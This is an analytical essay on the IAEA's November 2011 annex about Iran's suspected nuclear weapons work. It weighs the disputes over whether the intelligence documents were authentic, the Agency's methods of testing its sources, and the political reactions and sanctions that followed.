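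Iran's reply to the annex, published in French in the IAEA's *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2012), also drew conclusions that its evidence did not support. The Agency had acknowledged in May 2008 that it had not shown Iran the documents linking the green salt work to the missile. Iran presented this as proof that the collection was incoherent, although the Agency was describing only what it had shown Iran. Iran also cited the Agency's August 2009 report, which it paraphrased as saying that the Agency could not confirm the documents' authenticity, and argued that this proved the allegations baseless. If the paraphrase is fair, the Agency had acknowledged that it did not know whether the documents were genuine, which leaves forgery possible but does not establish it.

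Iran's better complaints were about procedure. It had to answer papers that the Agency was not allowed to copy for it. Iran also protested, in a text carried by Iran Watch, that the Agency had shown slides to member states before it finished assessing Iran's answers. In later notes, Iran quoted statements from a 1995 Board debate that safeguards should presume innocence and exclude intelligence data. Iran described these as concerns that some governments had raised, so they were not a rule the Board had adopted, but they show that unease about intelligence predated the Iranian case.

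Porter adds that the Agency reversed the burden of proof. In August 2009 it asked Iran to discuss the engineering studies for the missile so as "to exclude the possibility that they were for a nuclear payload". An innocent state would find it hard to rule that out, especially without copies of the studies. The Agency could still reasonably ask Iran to explain the facts Iran accepted, but it should have pressed those who supplied the documents just as hard about where the rest of the information came from.

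### Porter's case for an Israeli forgery

Porter, who interviewed Heinonen in November 2010, went further than Iran's published notes of 2008 and 2011. He listed eight indicators of fraud, concluded that the documents "cannot possibly be authentic" and named Israel as the forger. Five of the eight are judgements that details in the papers are highly implausible, such as a missile team being asked for its technical opinion on a uranium plant. Together these are some evidence of forgery, but real organisations do odd things. His more testable arguments concern a missile's shape, a project's number and handwriting on a letter.

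The drawings in the collection show the Shahab 3 missile with a simple conical nose, as Heinonen confirmed to Porter. In August 2004 Iran tested a missile with a new nose, which narrowed in stages like a baby's bottle. Porter argues that Iran would not have designed a nuclear payload for a nose it was abandoning, but that a foreign forger could not have known about the new one before the test.

Heinonen offered two explanations. The group that made the drawings worked for Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the suspected head of the programme, not for the missile programme. It may also have received its orders before the missile designers changed course.

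Porter answers the first with the March 2003 letter in which Fakhrizadeh's office asked a missile manufacturer for data. The letter shows contact between the two, but a group that has to ask for data is probably an outsider, so the letter fits Heinonen's explanation fairly well. Porter answers the second by citing Michael Elleman, who led a study of Iran's missiles for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Elleman estimated that Iran had introduced the new design two to five years before the 2004 test. That would be 2002 at the latest, before the earliest dated papers on the missile, from March 2003.

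Iran could have begun work on a new missile without giving up the old one. It announced in July 2003 that the Shahab 3 was operational. Porter thinks the announcement was a bluff, but engineers could still have used the existing missile for their first studies while others developed its successor. One would expect a forger to use the old shape, and it is a little surprising in a real programme, so it counts in favour of forgery. But it falls well short of the proof Porter claims.

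The project number 5/15 is harder to explain. In the intelligence, "Project 5" covers uranium work, including 5/13 (the green salt process) and 5/15 (an ore plant at Gchine). In February 2008 the IAEA reported that Iran's civilian Atomic Energy Organization had decided on 25 August 1999 to build the Gchine plant, "known as 'project 5/15'". An internal IAEA paper dated the start of the warhead programme to early 2002, more than two years later. Porter concludes that a forger knew the civilian code and built a fictional military project around it. When Porter put this to him, Heinonen said that the company involved, Kimia Maadan, had worked on other contracts which the IAEA had not reported. According to Porter, Heinonen did not dispute the date.

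Alternatively, a military programme that began in 2002 could have taken over a civilian project and kept its number, especially if it wanted the uranium. To get the number right, a forger would have needed a source inside Iran's nuclear organisation or access to its records. The number therefore poses problems for both the Agency's account and Porter's.

Porter repeats Iran's argument that it did not need a second way of making green salt because it already had its plant at Esfahan. An American analyst quoted by the Washington Post suggested that the smaller process was a fallback in case someone bombed Esfahan. A simpler reply is that the Agency had Esfahan under safeguards, so anyone who wanted uranium compounds without the inspectors' knowledge would have had to make them elsewhere. Porter also confuses green salt with the gas used for enrichment.

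His remaining physical evidence is a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan about the delivery of an industrial control system. The intelligence copy had handwritten notes that mentioned the leaders of the missile project. Iran produced what it said was the original, which had no notes. Soltanieh says he showed it in January 2008 to a team under Herman Nackaerts, then a senior safeguards official, and that Nackaerts accepted it as authentic.

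In August 2009 the Agency wrote that the letter showed a direct link between the documentation and Iran, while Porter called it hard evidence that someone had altered a key document. The clean letter shows that the suppliers had obtained at least one real piece of Iranian business correspondence, but not who wrote the notes that tied the letter to the missile.

The anonymous official suggested to Porter that Iran might have whited out the writing, or that there had been two originals. A document examiner could have checked for correction fluid. The Agency could also have asked the engineering firm how many copies it had sent, but the official gave no sign that anyone had.

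Porter's case that Israel wrote the papers is weaker than his case that they aren't genuine. Karsten Voigt, a German foreign ministry official, told the Wall Street Journal in 2004 that the information came from an Iranian dissident group, and an anonymous German source told Porter it came from "the Iranian resistance organization". Porter identifies this as the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an armed exile group that he says had earlier passed on Israeli intelligence about Iran's nuclear sites. He adds that Israel's Mossad set up a unit in 2003 to brief foreign journalists on Iran's nuclear work. This gives Israel a motive and a possible channel, but no witness or document connects Israel to the writing of the papers.

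Porter does weaken one account of how the documents were smuggled out of Iran. Der Spiegel reported in 2010 that they came from a businessman spying for Germany, whom Iran discovered in 2003. But some of the documents are dated January and February 2004, after he was reportedly caught. Either Der Spiegel's account has the wrong date or the wrong source, or the documents are unreliable. An error in the account is the most likely explanation because it was secondhand.

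He also suggests that a forger could have named Fakhrizadeh as head of the programme because the Agency already suspected him. In Common Dreams' *new revelations tear holes nuclear trigger story* (2010), he points out that Agency reports from 2004 onwards had noted Fakhrizadeh's interest in equipment with possible nuclear uses. A forger could have drawn on those reports, but if Fakhrizadeh really ran such a programme, one would also expect him to buy the equipment.

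Those who believed that Iran had run a weapons programme had other evidence besides these papers. In November 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted covert nuclear weapons work in 2003. According to press accounts that Porter cites, the agencies had intercepted Iranian officials arguing about the halt. Porter replies that the published fragments do not show what sort of work had stopped, and that it may have gone no further than plans. If the accounts are right, the intercepts are evidence of some weapons effort, but they cannot show that a particular letter or drawing is genuine, since a forger might well invent papers about a programme that existed.

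### The division inside the Agency

IAEA staff disagreed about the evidence. Porter wrote in Common Dreams (2008) that doubts about the documents had increased pressure within the Secretariat to distance the Agency from them. Albright told him that year that ElBaradei's office regarded them as forgeries. Mark Hibbs reported in the trade journal Nucleonics Week in 2009 that the department for external relations and policy also opposed relying on them. ElBaradei himself was more careful than Albright's remark suggests. In his 2011 memoir, as quoted by IPS, he wrote of the American material, "No one knew if any of this was real."

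Heinonen's safeguards department took the documents more seriously, though he told Porter that he did not claim they were genuine. A document is authentic if it was produced by the office and on the date shown on it, and credible if its contents are consistent with each other and with what the reader knows from other sources. A retyped page may be credible even though nobody can authenticate it, and a skilful forgery is designed to be credible. The department thought the documents credible enough to require a full answer from Iran. Its opponents within the Agency wanted the Agency to state openly that it could not authenticate them.

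According to Porter, the department had been pressing since September 2008 to publish its own assessment as an annex to one of the regular reports on Iran. ElBaradei resisted, despite pressure from the United States and its European allies. In September 2009 the draft reached the Associated Press and Albright's institute, which put excerpts online. Porter says Heinonen had leaked it to Western governments that summer, but he gives no source.

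The excerpts, as Porter quotes them, combine firm conclusions with tentative evidence. The department assessed that Iran had "sufficient information to be able to design and produce a workable implosion nuclear device", most of it probably from abroad. Porter objects that the only foreign document cited for this was the 15-page paper on casting uranium metal, which Iran had already given the Agency. The drafters only suspected that it belonged to a larger package. They also wrote that Iran's defence ministry "may still be conducting" a programme to develop a nuclear payload, citing the alleged studies, which described work from 2002 and 2003. Porter is right that papers that old cannot show what the ministry was doing in 2009.

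In the draft, the department was more cautious about the missile and did not believe that Iran could yet fit a nuclear payload to the Shahab 3 with any confidence that it would work. The draft also repeated the Agency's usual public statement that the information came from multiple sources and was generally consistent. An IAEA official, again anonymous, told Porter that one intelligence service might have obtained the material and shared it with others.

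### The neutron initiator paper

The Agency received more documents that same summer. According to IPS's summary of ElBaradei's memoir, they came directly from Israel. They included a two-page paper in Farsi about a four-year plan to produce a neutron initiator. Robert Kelley, a nuclear weapons expert who had led IAEA teams in Iraq, has said that ElBaradei did not find the paper credible. It had no chain of custody (a record of everyone who had handled it), no identifiable source and no official markings.

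Late in 2009 The Times of London published what appears to be the same paper, which an unnamed intelligence agency had supplied. It printed an English translation and what looked like a photocopy of the Farsi original. Porter reported that the CIA considered the document a fabrication, and noted that it had no security markings and named neither the issuing office nor a recipient. Oliver Kamm, a columnist at The Times, then disclosed that the apparent photocopy was a retyped version of "the relevant parts of the original document". The newspaper had not published the original because it might have led the Iranian authorities to the source.

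Kamm's reason is plausible, and an intelligence service would give the same one for removing the marks from the earlier papers. But retyping also removes almost everything an examiner could test. Nobody could compare the layout with that of real Iranian documents. Someone had also chosen which parts were relevant, and readers could not tell what the service had left out. Porter correctly concludes that there was no assurance against fabrication, but that does not settle whether the words were real.

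### A new Director General and new wording

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei as Director General in December 2009. In his first report on Iran, on 18 February 2010, the Agency described its information as "broadly consistent and credible" in its technical detail, its dates, and the people and organisations involved. Under ElBaradei, the Agency had written that the documentation was detailed and "appears to be generally consistent". The new wording dropped "appears" and added "credible". The safeguards department and its opponents had disagreed about whether the information was credible.

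The Agency had received new material in the meantime, including the papers that ElBaradei attributed to Israel, so the change may reflect more evidence as well as a new leader. A former IAEA official later told Porter that Amano had promised Washington to publish the annex in return for support for his candidacy. That account of a private remark comes from an unnamed source, and it concerns the annex, not the February 2010 wording. The new wording still did not call the documents authentic.

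## How the November 2011 annex weighed and worded the intelligence

Amano had called the information on Iran's suspected weapons work credible since February 2010, but he had published little of it. Hibbs (2011) observed in *Atomic Dreams*, the day after the annex came out, that much of it filled out allegations Amano had already reported in brief. The Agency also included a short account of how it had tested what governments told it.

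### Why Amano published

On 12 September 2011 Amano told the Board that he hoped to set out the basis for the Agency's concerns "so that all Member States are fully informed", according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors' September Meeting Convenes* (2011). The governments that had supplied the intelligence already knew at least their own part of it, while the rest relied on the Agency's brief reports and on what the Secretariat had shown them at meetings in Vienna.

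The inquiry had also stalled. Iran had not discussed the matter in substance since August 2008, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Detail Iran's Alleged Warhead Work* noted the Agency's frustration. In May 2011 Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, offered to take questions, but only if the Agency first declared that Iran had completed the 2007 work plan and that routine inspections would follow. Amano refused. On 30 October Abbasi suggested that the Agency's head of safeguards visit Iran "to remove ambiguities, if any". Amano replied that he was ready to send him to discuss the issues in the forthcoming report, and issued the report six days after that reply.

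New intelligence was arriving in the meantime. Amano (2011), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (Excerpts)*, told the Board in June that some of the suspected activities might have continued until recently. According to Hibbs, Western governments on the Board also spent the first half of the year pressing him to adopt a plan for dealing with Syria, North Korea and Iran. Hibbs nonetheless thought that Amano published because the Agency could not certify Iran's programme as peaceful after nearly a decade of investigation, and that power politics played no part. Both accounts may be right, since a Director General who already trusted the evidence would not have needed much pressing.

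The Board's rules require the Director General to notify it urgently of "any fact which may require its intervention", and leave him to judge what qualifies. In September 2011, *Reporting to the Board of Governors* (Hibbs, 2011) described two options for Amano. He could assess the evidence and let the governors decide whether Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, or he could declare Iran in non-compliance himself, as Blix had done with North Korea in 1993. Amano chose the first, so he did not have to settle whether weapons research without nuclear material could violate a safeguards agreement at all. Officials from some Board members had doubts about that.

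After presenting the report to the Board on 17 November, Amano defended it to journalists. "Can I sit on this information?" he asked, adding that it was his "duty to alert the world", according to UNifeed's *IAEA / IRAN REPORT WRAP* (2011), a summary from the UN's video news service. The report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), was marked "For official use only", and the Board did not lift the restriction until 18 November. But on 8 November, the day Amano sent the report out, Henderson's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2011) linked to a copy on the New York Times website. The Secretariat held its technical briefing for member states on 11 November, according to South Africa's governor, Minty, in *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*.

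### Three parts and twelve areas

The annex begins with ten paragraphs of history, from the exposure of the Natanz plant in 2002 to Iran's refusal to discuss the later intelligence. The next five discuss the credibility of the information, and the remaining forty-nine cover twelve areas of suspected activity. The Agency chose these areas by asking what a state would have to do to develop a nuclear weapon, and then looked for signs of each step. It called these signs indicators.

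| Area | What the Agency had from states | What it had from Iran, open sources or its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Programme structure | Organisation of the work, a halt order in late 2003, later resumption of some activities | Iran's confirmation that one of the research centres existed, though for a different purpose |
| Procurement | Use of cover companies | Some purchases and attempted purchases that the Agency uncovered |
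| Nuclear material | A project to supply uranium for secret enrichment | Iran's record of building enrichment plants in secret |
| Uranium metal components | Preparatory work without nuclear material; files from a smuggling network | A document from Iran; an interview with a member of the network |
| Detonators | Documents from 2002–2003 | Iran's statement that it had developed such detonators; two Iranian conference papers |
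| Explosive initiation system | Access to a design concept; an experiment in 2003 | Confirmation that the concept exists; a meeting with a foreign expert |
| Explosive tests with substitute materials | Mock components; a test chamber | Satellite images; a publication by the expert |
| Computer modelling | Studies of a weapon core in 2008 and 2009 | Iranian papers in related fields |
| Neutron initiator | Manufacture, possible experiments, a later four-year programme | Only a comparison with designs that the smuggling network allegedly supplied |
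| Preparations for a nuclear test | Trials of firing equipment; a paper on logistics and safety | Nothing |
| Fitting a payload into a missile | Engineering studies from 2002–2003 | Knowledge that the workshops in the papers existed |
| Payload firing system | Work on a prototype | Only an analysis of what the payload could be |

The evidence that the Agency could check for itself mostly concerned activities with more than one possible purpose. Iran said it had developed the detonators for civilian and conventional military use, and the Agency accepted that such uses existed, "albeit few". The papers the Agency found on neutron transport and explosives were like those that reactor physicists and conventional weapons engineers publish. The Agency could think of no purpose other than a nuclear explosive for the modelling studies of 2008 and 2009, but its information about them came from two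 states. The evidence on the neutron initiator and the preparations for a test also pointed plainly to a weapon, but it too came from states.

The uranium metal document is a partial exception. It covers the production of weapon components, and Iran itself handed it over. Pakistan confirmed that it had an identical copy. These facts establish that Iran had the document, but not that Iran had asked for it or used it.

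### How the Agency tested the information

In the 2011 annex, before making any accusation, the Agency explained why it trusted its sources. Hibbs attributes this to its experience over Iraq. He said in a Carnegie Endowment Q&A that since 2002 the Agency had needed to be extremely careful not to let member states mislead it, particularly those with large intelligence services. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, Amano said the Agency "does not take any information at face value" and reviewed material from third parties against everything else it had.

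The Agency first considered the volume and complexity of the alleged studies documentation, whose contents it described as "technically complex and interconnected". It also gave weight to the routine letters in the collection, which looked like the everyday correspondence of a formal programme. It used the same reasoning to answer the charge that the documents were forged. But even a large, genuine archive can include plans that nobody carried out, and its size does not show which plans went ahead.

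The Agency also questioned the state that had supplied the papers. At several meetings it asked about the forensics that state "had carried out on the documentation", meaning the technical examination of the papers and files, and tried to learn more about "the underlying sources". This partly answers Porter's suspicion that nobody in Vienna had asked. However, the state that had done the forensic work also wanted the Agency to believe the papers, and the Agency reported no forensic work of its own.

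The Agency also reported its questions to the supplier but not the answers, so readers cannot tell whether the supplier gave a full and convincing account of its informant or declined to give one. The Agency did not mention putting similar questions to any other government.

More than ten states had provided further information, including records of purchases, travel and payments. Such records can be useful because these transactions also leave traces with sellers, airlines and banks, which a forger does not control. The Agency wrote that this material "reinforces and tends to corroborate" the alleged studies documentation, and that it also covered activities "substantially beyond" it. The parts that went beyond the documentation could not corroborate it. The documentation deals largely with 2002 and 2003, so the allegations about later years depended on the newer material alone.

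The Agency's own research included satellite images, scientific publications and the results of inspections. Its staff had also interviewed people involved in relevant activities in Iran, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had sold Iran enrichment technology. In 2007 a member of the network told them that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. The Agency could partly check his account because its experts had reviewed a similar package from the same network in Libya in 2004, and a state had given them access to files from the network's computers, which included a newer version of the uranium metal document.

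These checks showed that the network had such designs to sell, but not that Iran had received more than the single document it acknowledged. Twenty paragraphs later, the Agency itself described the design information as "allegedly provided to Iran" by the network. The Agency also made fairly modest claims for the interviews in general. It said that they agreed with the other information on "time frames and technical content", but did not mention agreement on names or organisations.

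The Agency treated Iran's own statements as both confirmation and grounds for suspicion. It noted that Iran had acknowledged some of the information in the alleged studies documentation, but complained that many of Iran's answers had been imprecise, incomplete, slow or contradictory. Iran had also cleared the Lavisan-Shian site in Tehran, which once housed a military research centre, in late 2003 or early 2004. According to a footnote, Iran said it did so to return the land to the city.

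The Agency concluded that Iran's slow and partial answers had tended to increase its concerns. That was reasonable, but a government protecting conventional military secrets would also answer this way. Iran's conduct is stronger evidence that it was hiding something than that the documents correctly describe what it was hiding.

Finally, the Agency tested the information for consistency and found that, as a whole, it agreed on technical content, the people and organisations involved, and dates. Considering this together with its general knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme, the Agency judged the information "to be, overall, credible".

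### What "overall, credible" covers

The phrase applies to the whole body of information behind the twelve areas. It means that the Agency, after its checks, thought this information good enough to support its concerns and to require answers from Iran. It does not mean that every document was authentic or every event took place. The judgement could still be right if any single report were wrong, and the Agency did not indicate which reports it trusted least.

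Earlier in 2011 the IAEA had been more exact about Syria. Its safeguards department had recently adopted a scale of likelihood, which Hibbs gives as very likely, likely, less likely and unlikely. He compares it to one used by intelligence analysts at American national laboratories. Amano told the Board that a building destroyed in Syria was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, the top grade, and the Board cited Syria for non-compliance. In September Hibbs wrote that the same grade for Iran would give the Board grounds to act, and that anything lower would make a finding against Iran risky.

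The Agency did not apply the scale to any of the twelve areas. It had graded a single proposition in the Syrian case, that the building was a reactor, but in the Iranian case it graded the information and left readers to judge how probable each activity was. It may have thought the areas too varied for grades, or doubted that it could defend a high grade for some of them. The Board would have learned more from twelve separate grades than from one general phrase.

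The Agency's confidence does vary elsewhere in the report. For the years after 2003, it cited only "indications" that some activities had continued and did not claim a structured programme. It explained that it had less information about this period and so understood it less well.

Hibbs points out that the report does not estimate how close Iran was to a bomb or assign political responsibility. The Agency mentioned "senior Iranian figures" in the command structure and senior officials who ordered the halt in 2003, but it named no political leader. Hibbs, writing before the Board met, thought this omission might give Tehran its only face-saving argument.

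Readers soon lost these distinctions. At the Board meeting Amano spoke of "activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device", but UNifeed summarised the meeting as "credible information that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon". This changed a judgement mostly about the past into one about the present, and presented relevant activities as the construction of a weapon. Amano kept to the original phrase when he presented the final assessment in December 2015. In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors*, he recalled twelve areas of concern and information that was "overall, credible".

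### Suppliers without names

The Agency concealed which countries supplied its intelligence by calling each one "a Member State". It rarely indicated whether a country had been mentioned before. A report about the neutron initiator and a report about training courses both came from "a Member State", and nothing in the text shows whether it was the same one. Amano was equally vague in interviews. In *Washington Post Interview with IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (Excerpts)* (Weymouth, 2011), he said the information came from "various countries" and from the Agency's own sources.

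The Agency sometimes revealed more about its sources within a single passage. It attributed two claims about the explosive initiation system to "the same Member State", so both came from one state. In the passages on modelling, the neutron initiator and test preparations, it cited "a different Member State", which means that each drew on at least two states. In a few other places it referred to "two Member States".

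These phrases are of limited help because they do not let a reader identify the suppliers or work out how much of the evidence each provided. One government may have provided most of the important reports and the others only an invoice or a travel record. The state that provided the alleged studies documentation may also be one of the "more than ten". Henderson shortened the phrase to "ten countries" and urged Washington to build a consensus with them, but the annex does not show that all of them had supplied something important.

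The annex's verbs suggest how the Agency received its information. In three places, concerning experiments on recovering uranium, mock weapon components and the modelling studies, the Agency wrote that it had seen the material or had been able "to examine directly" at least some of it. The Agency probably received other reports as summaries or briefings, since it thought direct examination worth mentioning in these cases. Elsewhere the annex says that a state "informed" or "advised" the Agency of something, such as the move of Fakhrizadeh's office in February 2011, without indicating that the state provided any document.

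The Agency had for years called the main collection the "alleged studies documentation", and it kept the name after judging the information credible. It also wrote of work "said to have been conducted" and of prototypes that workshops had "allegedly" made. These words remind the reader that the Agency was passing on information from documents or governments. It used them inconsistently, and a sentence that opens with "information indicates" often continues as if stating a fact.

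The charts have the fewest qualifications. A diagram traces the suspected organisation from 1989 to 2011, and an attachment, which can be read in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2011), lists departments, projects and research centres by name and number. Projects 8, 9 and 10 have numbers but no titles, so the Agency either did not know what they were or chose not to say. A reader who saw only the diagram and the list could mistake them for Iran's own organisation chart.

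The Agency said its information came from "a wide variety of independent sources", and listed member states, its own efforts and Iran. The description is fair if it means that these three kinds of source were independent of one another. It does not establish that the member states got their information independently of each other, and the Agency did not say how many original informants were behind their reports.

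### Three reports or one

A calculation with invented numbers makes the importance of this clear. The numbers are the author's own and do not come from the IAEA. Suppose an analyst gives a claim one chance in ten of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three governments then report that it is true, and each report is three times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each independent report triples the odds:

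1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9, or odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

Now suppose that all three governments heard the story from one informant. The analyst has one report and two copies of it. Once the informant has spoken, the copies will arrive whether he was right or wrong, so they leave the odds unchanged:

1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3/9, or odds of 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

The claim is probably true if the three governments' reports are independent and probably false if they share an origin, though the reports may be worded identically in either case. If two of the governments shared an informant and the third had its own, the probability that the claim is true would be 50%.

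An analyst cannot tell from consistency alone whether reports are independent or come from one source. Three honest informants who worked on the same project will agree about its people, dates and equipment, but so will three copies of one informant's story, even if he invented it. Very close agreement can be a warning, because independent witnesses usually differ on small points. To tell the difference, the analyst has to know where each report began and who passed it on, or find a detail that a common source could not have known.

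The Agency's staff may have known more than they could print about whether the intelligence came from a shared informant, since they had asked the main supplier about its sources. Outside readers had only the finding that the information was consistent. For them, the evidence from outside the intelligence services deserves more weight than its share of the pages suggests, because a shared informant cannot explain it.

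### The initiation system and the foreign expert

The Agency searched most thoroughly for such evidence on the explosive initiation system. It began with one state's report that Iran "has had access to information on the design concept" of such a system. A footnote links that report to the short paper in English that Iran called document 18.

The Agency then independently confirmed that the concept exists and which country it came from. Nuclear-weapon states told the Agency that some known nuclear devices use the concept. This showed that the concept was real and relevant to weapons, but the claim that Iran had access to it still rested only on intelligence.

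The same state reported that Iran had used the system in at least one large experiment in 2003, and that such experiments took place in the region of Marivan. The Agency cited no satellite image, sample or witness for this, so this claim too rested on intelligence alone. The Agency noted that the system's dimensions fitted those of the payload in the missile papers but, as with the match it had reported in 2008, it did not show that the two sets of information had separate origins.

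The Agency wrote that it had "strong indications" that the foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop the system and the equipment for monitoring the experiments. A state told the Agency that he had spent much of his career working on this technology in his home country's nuclear weapons programme. The Agency did not name him or the country, but Henderson noted that the media had identified him as Russian.

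Agency staff read the expert's publications and met him. They verified "through three separate routes, including the expert himself", that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. He was "ostensibly" there to help develop a facility for making nanodiamonds, microscopic diamonds produced with explosives, and he also lectured on explosion physics. One of his publications later helped the Agency describe the suspected test chamber at Parchin.

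The man's stay in Iran is the best-supported fact in this part of the annex. He was one of the three routes the Agency used to verify it, and he knew where he had lived without relying on any intelligence service. The Agency did not identify the other two routes. His career in a weapons programme is less well supported, because the Agency attributed it only to a state, though his publications may have backed it up.

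Neither his presence in Iran nor his lectures on explosions show that he helped Iran with an initiation system, because an explosives specialist who came to make diamonds would also have been there in those years and given such lectures. The Agency's word "ostensibly" implies that the diamonds were a cover, but the Agency gave no direct evidence of this. It reported what he had told it about his time in Iran, but nothing he may have told it about initiation systems. The Agency should have told readers if he denied helping, and it would have had strong reason to publish an admission.

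The dates are also inconclusive. He left Iran in about 2002, and the reported experiment took place in 2003, but he could have taught Iranian engineers what they needed before he left. The Agency wrote that "the work of a foreign expert" assisted the development, which would cover even engineers who had only read his papers. The Agency could show that a man with the relevant knowledge was in Iran shortly before the reported experiment, but it presented no independent evidence linking him to the weapon component.

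Two states also reported that after 2003 Iran had done research with a smaller version of the system, "albeit in connection with non-nuclear applications". The Agency thought this work could still help improve a weapon. Iran had said in its written reply of May 2008 that it did not understand the subject and had carried out no such activities, and it had since refused to discuss the matter.

### What the missile was meant to carry

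Most of the missile papers describe engineering problems that any heavy payload would create, so the Agency had to decide what the payload was. It did this by elimination, working with experts from member states "other than those which had provided the information in question". An attachment to the annex reproduces the result as a grid, which the Secretariat had first shown to member states in February 2008.

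The grid compares six possible payloads (biological, chemical, high explosive, electromagnetic pulse, satellite and nuclear) with features of the design and related papers. These features include the payload's mass and dimensions, a high-voltage generator, several detonators, a firing system that could set the payload off in the air, and a test sketch with a deep shaft. They also include the lack of an antenna and of any way for the chamber to leave the capsule or release its contents. The experts rated how well each payload fitted each feature, from likely to impossible, and then how well it fitted the whole package.

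The method works because different features count against different possible payloads. A satellite would be of little use if it couldn't leave the capsule or send a signal. A conventional explosive charge could burst in the air, but there would be little reason to test it in a deep shaft. The Agency concluded that it could rule out every non-nuclear payload that might have an airburst option.

Using outside experts was a sensible precaution. A government that hands over drawings usually has a view of what they show, while these experts had not supplied the material and had less reason to defend it. But because they worked from the same papers, their independent judgement did not give the Agency any independent evidence.

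The shaft, for example, appears in a sketch of a test arrangement, not in the plans for the missile. It therefore counts against a conventional payload only if the sketch and the missile belong to the same programme, which Iran disputed. The grid would also have produced the same result if a forger had assembled the collection to suggest a nuclear warhead. Elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete, and the annex does not explain how the experts chose their six.

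Two paragraphs before announcing the result, the Agency wrote more cautiously that the activities of Project 111 "may be relevant to the development of a non-nuclear payload", although they were "highly relevant to a nuclear weapon programme". The two statements are compatible if the cautious one refers to the general engineering and the firmer one to the full set of features, including the firing system. But Henderson quoted only the firmer one and introduced it as a conclusion about Iran's work on the missile, omitting the condition that the papers be true. Iranian officials had agreed in 2008 that the information, if true, described a nuclear weapons programme, so the remaining dispute was over whether the papers were a true record of work in Iran.

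## Objections to the annex and to the use of intelligence, 2011–2015

In late October 2011, before the annex came out, Russia's Foreign Ministry warned that publication would strain diplomacy and could block serious talks, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Iran Report* (2011). The day after Amano sent the report to the Board, Moscow dismissed it as a politicised compilation of known facts that recalled the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

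The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press Release in Response to International Atomic Energy Agency Director General* (2011) asked what information the Secretariat had relied on and how it had verified that the information was authentic. The question was fair, because the Agency had described its checks only in outline, and the only forensic work it mentioned was the supplier's own. But the ministry called the contents "known facts," which is hard to reconcile with doubting their authenticity, unless "known" meant only that others had already alleged them. It also complained that the Agency had ignored Iran's October offer of talks. Amano had replied to the offer, though he published the report without waiting for a meeting.

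### The vote and the sanctions

On 18 November the Board passed a resolution on Iran by 32 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. The U.S. State Department's *Iran IAEA Resolution Passes* (2011), an internal alert sent that morning, lists how each country voted. Cuba and Ecuador voted against, and Indonesia abstained. Russia, China, Brazil, Egypt, India and South Africa all voted in favour.

The sponsors won this majority by asking for little. The text set Iran no deadline and did not report it to the Security Council, which AFP, in an article carried by Space Daily, attributed to Chinese and Russian misgivings. It called on Iran to comply with its obligations and described closer dialogue between Iran and the Agency as "essential". A government could vote for that without believing every document in the file, so the 32 votes show broad agreement that Iran should answer the questions but are much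 weaker evidence of what governments thought of the intelligence. Cuba did base its vote on the intelligence, recalling the lies told about Iraq in 2003, according to the Havana Times.

American officials claimed more than the Agency had. In *Statement by Secretary Clinton on IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran* (2011), Secretary of State Clinton said that Iran had pursued technologies that "could only be applied to a nuclear weapons program", although the Agency had accepted that several of the activities had other uses. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Today's Resolution by the IAEA Board* (2011) credited Amano with describing Iran's "systematic efforts to develop a nuclear weapon", but did not mention that he had dated the structured programme to before the end of 2003.

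The United States imposed new sanctions soon after the report, by 22 November 2011, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *After IAEA Report, Waiting for Russia's Next Move on Iran* (2011). In January 2012 the European Union was planning to phase in an oil embargo. The Security Council imposed no new sanctions. A Russian deputy foreign minister, Gennady Gatilov, had said that other countries would see further sanctions as "an instrument for regime change in Tehran", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Russia*.

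This campaign for sanctions predated the annex. According to Foreign Policy Blogs (2011), the Senate renewed its calls for sanctions on Iran's central bank before the report came out, and the Ploughshares Fund's *UN Nuclear Agency Revisits Prior Iran Findings* noted that a House committee already had a severe sanctions bill before it. On 9 January, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had begun enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, which gave the Europeans another reason for the embargo they were planning. *Iran Update*, from the British-American research group BASIC, listed the two developments side by side. Time magazine said the report was unlikely to change any major government's position.

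The Board adopted its resolution in direct response to the annex. The annex probably affected sanctions less, and mainly in their timing. It gave governments that already wanted sanctions a better public argument for them, under the IAEA's name. In September 2012 the Board voted 31 to 1 to criticise Iran's lack of cooperation. Arms Control Today reported that Egypt and Tunisia, which had voted yes the year before, abstained along with Ecuador.

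### Whether the annex was new

Robert Kelley, the former IAEA inspection leader who had recorded ElBaradei's doubts about the neutron initiator paper, became the annex's most persistent critic. He had worked in the American nuclear weapons laboratories for about thirty years and had reviewed the original data on Iran in 2005, according to the London Review of Books' *Old News*. In The Real News Network's *Robert Kelley*, a November 2011 interview, he said he had gone through the technical pages paragraph by paragraph. The press had already reported most of what he found there, some of it as early as 2004.

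Few defenders of the annex disputed that much of the evidence was old. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's Iran Report* (2011) said that the outline was familiar and that the detail was the contribution. Foreign Policy Blogs replied that the age of the evidence "wasn't the point", because the Agency had brought it together for the first time. *Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, from the London defence institute RUSI, said that publishing the older record helped restore the Agency's image.

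Old evidence can still be true, and most governments had previously had to rely on leaks and short summaries. But Kelley's point matters because a reader who had already taken the laptop documents into account in 2005 should not have counted them again in 2011. For that reader, the new element was the Agency's judgement that the information was credible, so the annex could change his mind only as far as he trusted the people who made that judgement.

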